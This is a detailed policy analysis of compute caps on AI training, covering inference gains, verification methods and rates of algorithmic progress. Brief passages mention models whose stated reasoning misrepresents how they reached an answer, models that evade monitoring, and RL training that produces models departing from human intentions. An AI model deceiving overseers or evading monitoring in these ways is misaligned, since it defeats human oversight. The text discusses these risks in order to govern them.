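| EU AI Act | Duties above 10^25 FLOP | Counted | Not mentioned | Not limited | 1.1 × 10^24, if rejected answers count |
| California's SB 53 | Duties above 10^26 operations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not limited | 10^23 |

The totals differ by a factor of about 1,000, but the student model would be legal under both proposed caps. MIRI's proposal counts compute narrowly and sets a low limit, while Aguirre's counts it broadly and sets a high limit. A cap that combined Aguirre's limit with MIRI's way of counting would be much weaker than either proposal.

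### The case against counting only training

*The Inference Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that current rules wrongly assume that a model's ability is fixed when its training ends. A developer can avoid extra scrutiny by keeping a training run below a threshold and using heavy inference to reach frontier performance. Safety tests before release use a fixed inference budget, so they can miss abilities that appear when users run more inference. Regulators also cannot properly audit a system whose reasoning is hidden, or whose visible reasoning does not reliably reflect how it reached its answer.

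The point about testing has the best support, because AISI and Irregular found that recent models perform better with much larger inference budgets than evaluators normally allow. The paper recommends evaluating models at several inference budgets and logging their reasoning in regulated uses, neither of which requires a new threshold.

The gain to a developer from staying under a threshold is less certain. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 with repeated sampling or longer reasoning. This factor of 100 is at the upper end of what is plausible for long agent tasks with feedback, and far too high for questions that depend on knowledge.

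Ansari also lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get around a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, adding parameters to a trained model, and using more inference than usual. A count that carried over all earlier compute, as Aguirre's does, would address the first three. No method of counting training compute can address the fourth, because extra inference involves no additional training.

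Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold only needs to work as a first filter. Ansari agrees that thresholds help pick out potentially capable models, but considers them insufficient for governing what happens after training. The first-filter defence is reasonable for the laws in force. A model that falls below the EU threshold avoids some duties, but the Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk on other grounds. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some evaluations and paperwork.

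A cap makes both kinds of error more serious, because it allows dangerous models below the limit and prohibits harmless ones above it. The number of capable models below a given threshold is also growing. Going by McCandlish's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below California's threshold.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In a post of 22 November 2026, OpenAI suggested limiting a measure of what training achieves instead of the compute it uses. Pachocki proposed comparing models by perplexity and setting common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative abilities to appear when loss, the logarithm of perplexity,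 reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November. They want developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to pass each threshold only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

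Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, according to the Chinese-language report by 凤凰网, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). First, loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Second, developers can very easily make loss look worse by changing how they train, without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

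A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed its o3, which scores higher on Anthropic's index of ability.

Manipulation is a more serious problem for perplexity than for FLOP. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones exist. Some changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, might not be tricks. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities a company had hidden.

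Even honest developers would have trouble comparing their per-token scores. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second seems much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. Larsen and colleagues expect a third party could easily provide a shared set of texts for the comparison.

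### What happens when a rule limits one measure

Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning is a prediction, but it is credible because OpenAI progressed from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. A developer who could not improve its pretraining could turn to reinforcement learning instead. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. That AI could then build more capable systems under the same perplexity limit. They still favour the proposal because it would slow progress and other limits could follow.

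Shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning in response to a cap could also make models more dangerous at a given level of ability. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If that is typical, a cap could produce weaker models that are harder to trust.

The same incentive exists under a FLOP cap that covers only pretraining. It largely disappears if all training counts towards one total, because every operation used for reinforcement learning then leaves one fewer for pretraining. MIRI's separate limit on post-training also weakens it, provided developers cannot keep starting new runs. The incentive then shifts to whatever is not counted, which in MIRI's draft is inference, scaffolding and perhaps generating training data.

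The two kinds of limit also differ in how they affect the use of better training methods. Under a FLOP cap, a developer can use a better method at once, so ability rises while the compute count stays the same. Under a perplexity cap, a better pretraining method is of little use until the limit loosens, but companies would still have reason to look for one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among Anthropic's objections. Larsen and colleagues worry that unused methods would build up, since someone could leak or steal them, and any company that broke the rules could use them to advance very quickly. They would like the proposal better if it also limited research on pretraining methods.

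Adding inference to the total does not solve the problem either. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues recommend including inference in any measure of performance, because it can substitute for training. But if a regulator added the two in FLOP, a 100-million-token attempt would increase a 10^24 FLOP total by only 0.002%, even where that inference turned failure into success. If the regulator instead counted all the inference a company sells, a popular chatbot would exceed the limit by answering many easy questions. Inference needs its own limit, either on the inference budget for one task or on the number of chips that work together.

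MIRI combines its training limits with restrictions on research and on unmonitored chips, and Aguirre combines a training cap with a limit on computing speed. Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. If negotiators could agree only on a cap on training FLOP, they would have to set it low enough to account for the gains developers could make from inference, scaffolding and better methods, and lower it as those gains grew.

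## Whether limits on post-training and inference could be checked

A limit on post-training or inference works only if inspectors can tell what a developer's chips were used for. For limits on training, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. Inspectors count the chips in a data centre, the operator keeps a register of everything the chips run, and the inspectors confirm as much of the register as they can. The data centre passes if the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

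The lower the limit, the more chip time inspectors have to account for. At the speed that MIRI's draft agreement assumes for training, 10,000 H100 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for about 96% of that chip time. To rule out one of 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit on post-training, they would have to account for 99.6%. A single 100-million-token attempt at a task, by a model with 100 billion active parameters, takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. To rule that out, they would have to account for all but about a millionth of the chip time.

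### What inspectors can observe

Chip counts and running times give an upper limit on FLOP but do not show what kind of work the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups the ways to find out into on-chip mechanisms, off-chip mechanisms, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes.

A verifier could check declared work by repeating part of it in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. Small rounding differences used to make this difficult, because an operator could blame them for a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that a verifier can reproduce the results of modern inference software exactly if it knows a few key facts about how the software ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record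 a cluster's network traffic as evidence for such checks, though it would not reveal undeclared chips. Repeating the work also requires access to code and weights. Scher and Thiergart consider this a major drawback because governments may guard them as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

Monitoring chips with electrical sensors does not require continuing access to code. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one chip for 23.4 hours. A detector trained only on idling and permitted inference flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing prohibited training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The model in the experiment had only 168 million parameters, and the method works only if inspectors have a complete and honest recording of the permitted work.

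In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether a power meter for a whole facility could reveal AI training. When the operator did not try to hide anything, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method relies on the regular rise and fall in power as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so other work with a similar rhythm can also cause false alarms.

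Chips that counted their own operations would provide more direct evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would issue signed certificates of their activity, which could help distinguish between pretraining, post-training and deployment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

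### Why reinforcement learning is hard to classify

Most of these methods try to distinguish training from inference, but reinforcement learning includes both. It spends most of its time generating attempts, and during that time the chips do much the same work as chips that serve customers.

Wilhelm and Kao divide the compute for this kind of post-training into three parts:

total FLOP = generating attempts + updating the weights + running any model that scores them

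An inspector who recognised only the updates could miss most of the compute in a run. Suppose a model learns from one in ten of its attempts. For each token it learns from, it uses about 20 FLOP per active parameter to generate ten tokens and 6 to learn from one. The inspector would then count only about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP of a 10^23 FLOP run, and would also miss any compute used to score the attempts, which these figures leave out.

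Whether generating text counts as training depends on how the text is used afterwards. A developer may send a million answers to customers or train a model on them, and the chips that generate the answers use the same amount of electricity either way. An inspector therefore has to trace whether the text is used to update any model's weights, which usually requires reading code. Kimpson's single-chip experiment does not establish how well sensors would work here, because its training runs were ordinary fine-tuning.

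Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that does not require reading code. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text of questions and answers but not the much larger weight updates that groups would have to exchange in a big training run. The restriction could use existing technology, but Scher and Thiergart warn that it may stop working if developers change how they train models. Limits as low as MIRI's would also require smaller groups or further monitoring, since 128 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in about nine days and 10^24 in three months.

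### Small clusters and the limit on post-training

MIRI's draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to remain outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume training with 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak speed is about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and chips that achieve half their peak:

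16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At this speed, 10^23 FLOP takes about 73 days. The cluster rule therefore makes it impractical to exceed the draft's main training limit on unmonitored chips, but does much less to enforce the limit on post-training. Unmonitored clusters would have to be limited to one or two chips for 10^23 FLOP to also take two years. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the limit to 8 chips, which would double the time to 146 days. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may become quite difficult to find.

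Verification would become more expensive as the limit fell. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold as the amount above which a violation becomes possible, and says that all compute above it needs verification. A lower threshold subjects many more owners to verification, most of whom have no plans to train anything dangerous.

Reinforcement learning would take longer than 73 days. If chips reach only 5–20% of their peak speed in this stage, as Epoch AI assumes, 16 chips would need between six months and two years to perform 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning on finished answers uses chips more efficiently and may need very little compute. The Shanghai researchers' training on o1's answers took roughly 9 × 10^18 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about ten minutes. A limit on FLOP or chips can't realistically stop training that small.

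### Whether a limit on inference would bind

The easiest inference limit to check is a cap on speed. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the combined rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues consider data centres of that size hard to hide. Measuring compute by speed also has a precedent in the 2023 US executive order, since revoked. According to Ansari, the order imposed reporting requirements on cloud companies with clusters above the same speed and a certain network bandwidth.

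This cap would restrict very large or very fast deployments. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, 10^20 FLOP/s is enough for 500 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model generates 50 tokens a second, that is 10 million copies, or 1 million if the chips reach only a tenth of their rated speed. Deployments of leading models could reach that scale. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies of it.

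The speed cap would not restrict one compute-heavy task such as the 100-million-token attempt, which uses a fifth of a second of the allowance, and lowering the cap would not help much. Spread over a week, the attempt would need an average of 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 3% of one H100's rated speed. The model's 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than two H100s can hold. A speed cap low enough to prevent the attempt would therefore prevent people from running the model at all.

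The formula behind these figures omits attention, the computation that relates each new token to earlier text. In a conventional transformer with 80 layers and an internal width of 10,240, which has about 100 billion parameters, attention over 100,000 tokens adds about 3.3 × 10^11 FLOP for each new token, raising the total by a factor of about 2.6. The formula also omits any second model that checks the answers and the ordinary computers that run an agent's tools. Reusing stored results lowers the total, because the chips process less of the text afresh. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the attempt would take only two seconds at the speed cap.

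A limit on tokens per task could constrain inference, but someone would have to define a task. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that an agent may store the results of one run and use them in another, that several parties can share the work, and that agents which learn continuously make inference hard to separate from training. Ord notes in the original article for Forethought that a threshold including inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

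Commercial providers can already enforce a limit per customer. Ansari's survey of inference controls found that all four major providers examined count the tokens in each request and limit how fast each customer can use them. The present limits are far too loose to restrict one task. In May 2026 Anthropic's standard tiers allowed from 30,000 up to 10 million input tokens a minute, so an agent that used 100 million could finish in about 56 hours on the lowest tier and in ten minutes on the highest. Nobody keeps token counts for people who run open-weight models on their own chips.

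### What inference controls would cost

A token limit would affect legitimate and harmful work alike. A limit of 1 million tokens, for example, would prevent the gains that McFadyen and colleagues found on research-level maths. A company that wants to test its own network for weaknesses may need as many tokens as an attacker. Restrictions on bandwidth might instead block images and video while allowing text, according to Scher and Thiergart.

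Ansari also notes that monitoring each inference request affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring each training run does not, and that the law on such monitoring lags behind the technology. A developer carries out a few large training runs, while its customers make a huge number of requests, many about private matters. The survey also found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. Strict controls under an international agreement could therefore burden ordinary customers while giving rival governments little assurance about each other.

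Scher and colleagues accept that dangerous existing models may make controls on inference necessary. They also think it is much easier to check whether anyone is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, and that the second task may become impossible as models improve. Inference controls would therefore become harder to enforce as they became more necessary, which is a reason to impose training limits early.

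Total inference FLOP would be a poor thing to limit, because if a model can do serious harm in one task, the main concern is who can use it and for what. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing such a model's weights inside a closely monitored data centre. This could work for closed models, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

### Alternatives to counting inference

Several other measures could reduce the gains from post-training and inference without a count of inference FLOP:

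| Measure | What inspectors check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on unmonitored clusters | Where chips are and how they connect | Single expensive tasks and small fine-tuning runs |
| List of approved training methods | The code and data of large runs | Runs too small to report, and scaffolding |
| Research restrictions | What specialists are working on | Methods that people already know |
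| Tests with large token budgets | What a finished model can do | Later improvements in scaffolding |

A list of approved methods deals best with classifying reinforcement learning, because inspectors can read the training code before a run and see whether it includes reinforcement learning, instead of inferring this from the chips' behaviour. Governments may resist giving inspectors access to the code, however, and under MIRI's draft this review would apply only to runs above 10^22 FLOP.

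Research restrictions would slow the discovery of new methods, and inspectors would check compliance mainly by monitoring people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and suggest interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in some organisations. Extending these checks to scaffolding would be much harder, because scaffolding is ordinary software and, they estimate, millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that others could use such verification methods to do harm.

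Ord considers rules that would cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, or above a smaller amount such as 10^24 if their post-training prepares them for heavy inference. Ord acknowledges that this second threshold would make the rules more complicated and less clear. The post-training condition would also do little to distinguish between leading models, since nearly all of them now get reasoning training.

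Testing with large token budgets measures the combined effect of training and inference, so evaluators don't need to know how much each contributed. Ord notes that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. Inspectors would have to give the model they test good tools and scaffolding, and confirm that it is the one in use.

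A safety margin can allow for users who spend more than the evaluators. In AISI's example, each doubling of the budget added about 5.4 percentage points to the success rate, so a tenfold increase would add about 18. If regulators considered a success rate of 50% dangerous, they could allow for users with ten times the evaluators' budget by acting on any model that scored above 32% with 100 million tokens. At the price of AISI's most expensive run, testing 100 tasks ten times each would cost up to about $120,000 with 100 million tokens per run and $1.2 million with a billion. The margin is only a rough guide, because some abilities appear suddenly. For example, no model would have completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in a test limited to 10 million tokens.

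MIRI's objection that tests come too late is strong for new models but not for pre-cap models, which exist whether or not anyone tests them. Tests could identify which closed models need tighter access or should be shut down. If a model with public weights failed, governments could not recall it, and their main remaining option would be to restrict the chips people use to run it.

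## How much faster a cap would have to fall

A lower cap, or one that falls faster, is easier to check than a limit on inference. But to hold new models at a fixed level of ability, negotiators would have to decide how low the cap should start and how fast it should fall.

### The cap that holds ability constant

With the gains after pretraining included, effective compute becomes

effective compute = training FLOP × pretraining efficiency × post-training gain × inference gain

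The last three factors equal 1 on a reference date and grow as methods improve. Scaffolding belongs with inference here, because it works mainly by using more tokens. To hold effective compute at a chosen level E, the cap has to be

cap = E / (pretraining efficiency × post-training gain × inference gain)

Some of the gain may arrive only once, as a factor G, while the rest multiplies by r every year. After t years the cap is then

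cap = E / (G × r^t)

If E is 10^24 FLOP and only pretraining efficiency improves, threefold a year, the cap after three years is 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, as in the earlier example. A one-off tenfold gain, roughly what reasoning training added to the first reasoning models in maths and science, makes the cap ten times lower throughout, so it starts at 10^23 FLOP and reaches 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP after three years. Pretraining gains alone would take 2.1 years to lower the cap tenfold, so negotiators who forgot the one-off gain would in effect be using a cap that was 2.1 years out of date.

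If post-training and inference gains together double every year instead, r is 6 and the cap after three years is 10^24 / 216, or 4.6 × 10^21. This is close to the cap for the one-off gain, but after about 3.3 years the recurring gain requires the lower cap.

Progress made before an agreement takes effect also matters. MIRI imagines its draft entering into force one to two years after publication. At 3x progress a year, a limit with the same effect as 10^24 FLOP at the time of drafting would have to be 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. MIRI keeps the limit at 10^24 FLOP but gives this expected progress as one reason for setting it well below the compute of the leading models.

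### When the factors depend on each other

The formula assumes that each gain is the same regardless of the model's size and the developer's other techniques. Suppose reasoning training multiplies effective compute by 10 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP but by only 5 for one trained with 2 × 10^23. To keep models to 10^24 effective FLOP, the formula, with a gain of 10, gives a cap of 10^23 FLOP. But a model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP has only 10^24 effective FLOP, so the cap could be twice as high. If the technique instead helped small models more, with a gain of 20 at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the cap would have to be half what the formula gives.

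Improvements in pretraining seem to help large runs more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, less than chips improved over the same period. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) uses results from a public contest to train a model the size of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. It finds that the FLOP required fell by about 1.6x a year between 2019 and 2026 with the data held fixed, and by about 2.2x with better data included. At 1.6x a year, a cap would take almost ten years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. The contest runs are far smaller than any that a cap would target, though, so the rate at 10^23 FLOP could be considerably higher.

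Past rates may also be a poor guide to what researchers would do under a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, so progress stalls once compute stops growing. It also suggests that, because researchers were scaling up, they may have found methods that work best in large runs. A lasting cap could lead them to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

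Benchmark results give less reason to expect slow progress at small scales. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute required for modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied. Improvements shared across the industry contributed only a factor of 7.5, and the rest came from techniques particular to one developer or model. The models studied were non-reasoning models, so reasoning training does not explain the fall. A cap has to account for the most efficient developer, and the largest savings occurred below the frontier, where a cap would hold new models.

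### The threefold estimate

The usual figure of 3x a year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They related the loss of 231 language models to each model's size, data and date, and found that the compute required for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). A later recalculation widened the range to between 1.5 and 64.

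*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a figure of about 3.5x a year from the length of tasks models can complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2x to 6x and treats inference scaling as a further gain.

Ho and colleagues deliberately left out improvements made after pretraining. Adding reasoning models to their data would have changed little, because reinforcement learning barely affects pretraining loss. Their estimate of 3x a year therefore covers only one factor in the formula for how fast a cap would have to fall.

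It may be too high even for that factor. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, argues that much of the measured progress comes from one-time changes, above all the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Developers gained more from the same invention as they trained larger models, and this appeared in the statistics as continuing progress. The essay estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. If the essay is right, a cap would stop part of the 3x simply by stopping the scaling. But the estimate leaves out better training data, which the essay describes as important.

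### Scher's sixtyfold estimate

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. This is the kind of progress that matters for a cap meant to keep new models below a known level.

Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and models from 2023 to 2025. For a range of scores, Scher plotted the first model to reach each score and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A straight line through these points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the annual fall in the compute needed for that score. The weighted average across scores was a 57-fold fall per year, rounded to 60 in the title, while the median was 16-fold. Scher's overall guess for the following year was a 20-fold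 fall, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese developer Alibaba, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It outscored Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which was about seven and a half months older and had taken about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That 11-fold fall in training compute is equivalent to a fall of about 46-fold in a year. The newer model was a reasoning model and wrote about seven times as many tokens on the index, but its total inference compute was still lower because it uses 3 billion parameters per token, compared with 72 billion for the older model.

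The results for single scores ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, and a critic argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that two models known for inefficient training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had made the later savings look larger. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44x and an unchanged median of 16x, and the critic withdrew the second point. They disagreed less about their forecasts than about the method. For one score, Scher predicted that the compute required would fall 20-fold over the next year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

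*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar comparison to check its main analysis and found falls of between 2x and 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. It calls the method quite unreliable because it had so few data points. One pair of models, released about a month apart, differed fivefold in training compute, which would imply a fall of 5^12, or about 240 million, times over a year. Scher replied that the paper's preferred method has the same problem, since a crucial constant in it depends on only 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama.

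Other objections concern what the scores measure. Later models are more likely to have been trained for these tests or on leaked questions, and Scher accepts both as limitations. The analysis also uses each reasoning model at its highest setting, so part of the apparent saving in training compute comes from longer inference. Scher counts reasoning training as real progress, as the transformer was, and considers the inference cost of most tasks too small to matter. This is reasonable for judging what someone misusing a model could do with it, but the estimate therefore already includes post-training gains and some inference gains.

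Estimates from 2026 have not narrowed the range much. In February, Ho, writing for Epoch AI, put progress at about 10x a year with all training included, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. Barnett (2026) still cites 3x to 60x in MIRI's *The Closing Window*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

A cap would probably slow catch-up progress, because much of it relies on distillation from stronger and stronger models. Smaller models could still be distilled from pre-cap ones, but once they came close to the same level, there would be no stronger legal model to distill from. Scher's rate could therefore hold for a while after a cap began and then drop.

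### Counting a gain twice

A regulator who starts from an estimate of 3x a year has to add the gains from post-training and inference. The 60x estimate already includes those gains because it is based on benchmark scores. Multiplying 60 by another 2 would count them twice, raising the rate to 120x a year and leaving the cap after three years at one-eighth of the level the estimate supports.

A one-off gain can also inflate an annual rate. If reasoning training brought a tenfold saving once during a two-year period, it would multiply each year's measured progress by √10, or about 3.2. Removing it would reduce a rate of 60x a year to about 19x, and 16x to about 5x. The correction to Scher's figures could be larger or smaller, since the data for different scores cover different periods. But a regulator who lowers the starting cap tenfold for reasoning training and then applies the full 60x would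 correct for the same gain twice.

The post-training and inference factors overlap too, because the tenfold gain in early reasoning models already includes a factor of about 3.2 from longer thinking. Counting that factor twice would unjustifiably lower the cap from 10^23 to about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

Some published growth rates include factors that a cap already controls. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. A FLOP cap stops the first two from increasing the size of a training run, so only the factor of 3 for algorithms belongs in the formula.

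Falling costs are misleading for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 had cost seven years earlier. The essay attributes a factor of roughly 6 to hardware, 2.5 to running the chips more efficiently, 5 to better learning algorithms and 8 to better data. Only the last two reduce the number of FLOP needed. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40, or about 1.7x a year, compared with 2.5x a year for cost.

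### What the different rates would mean

The table applies the main estimates to a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP. The last column uses 10^22 FLOP because MIRI's draft requires no permission for training below that amount.

| Annual fall | Basis | Cap after three years (FLOP) | Years to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Pretraining efficiency only | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 |
| 6x | The same, with other gains doubling every year | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 |
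| 10x | Ho's best guess in 2026, all training | 10^21 | 2.0 |
| 20x | Scher's overall guess | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.5 |
| 60x | Scher's weighted average | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 |

If the cap fell 60-fold each year, after three years it would allow about 77 minutes of training on one H100, at the speed MIRI's draft assumes. A cap that low would effectively ban training language models.

Verification would become impractical even sooner. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest cluster inspectors can leave unmonitored has to shrink at the same rate as the compute a dangerous model requires. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip after 2.5 years if that compute shrank 3x a year, 1.5 years at 6x, or 8 months at 60x. After that, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips and eventually consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as morally undesirable even if it were possible.

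A falling cap can therefore offset improving methods for a few years at most, unless the improvement slows.

### Whether inference gains keep coming

The gains from longer inference are limited for any one model. By the estimates above, longer inference can replace a factor of 3 to 10 in training compute on closed maths and science questions, and perhaps 10 to 100 on long agent tasks with feedback. If users exploited this gradually, doubling the gain each year, they would reach a limit of 10 after 3.3 years and a limit of 100 after 6.6. Once they reached the limit, r in the formula would fall from 6 back to 3. With a limit of 10, the cap after five years would be 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 1.3 × 10^20 if the doubling continued.

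The limit can move, however, as models and scaffolding get better at using large token budgets. Inference is also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year, or about 3x after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. If a user could run three times as much inference every year for the same money, and replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes one to two orders of magnitude more inference, this would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.7 to 3 each year.

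Adding the whole fall in the price of a given score to the formula would count some progress twice. Part of that fall comes from small models becoming able to do what large ones did before, which the training-side estimates already include. Inference gains are best treated as a one-off correction for the budgets that users can afford when the cap begins, plus a smaller recurring correction for better scaffolding and cheaper tokens.

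### Whether research restrictions would slow the fall

Research into better methods could continue under a cap on training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations, estimated how many would have been possible under various compute limits, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The contest that Gundlach analysed runs on eight H100s, half of what MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

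Barnett therefore expects that governments would have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If restrictions slowed progress from 3x to 1.5x a year, the cap could take 11 years instead of 4 to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, which an average rate doesn't show. The transformer alone brought a gain of about 7x, or nearly two years of progress at 3x a year, and they say the next jump could come from better use of fine-tuning or inference. MIRI's draft leaves research on prompting and scaffolding legal, so its restrictions would affect the inference factor least.

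AI systems that do research could invalidate the assumption of a constant rate. Tadepalli models whether progress would keep accelerating with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed, and finds that it does in 49% of simulations. The speed of efficiency improvements accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training or experiments, so it can't show how much a cap would help. But it does show why restrictions aimed only at human researchers might fail if models trained before the cap can do the research.

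### Why no rate of decline reaches pre-cap models

For a model trained before the cap, the formula uses the FLOP from its original training run. Suppose the largest such model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If post-training and inference gains double every year, its effective compute rises to 4 × 10^27 FLOP in three years, measured against the methods in use when the cap began. A cap falling 6x a year holds new models' effective compute at 10^24 FLOP over those years, 4,000 times lower, and a faster-falling cap would widen the gap.

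MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training for models that predate the cap. That is 10% of the training compute of a 10^24 FLOP model, but only 0.02% for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model. The limit looks very strict for the largest models when compared with typical post-training. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of pretraining compute, and Scher thinks post-training took less than 10% for the vast majority of models in the catch-up analysis. For a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model, even 1% would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 50 times the limit.

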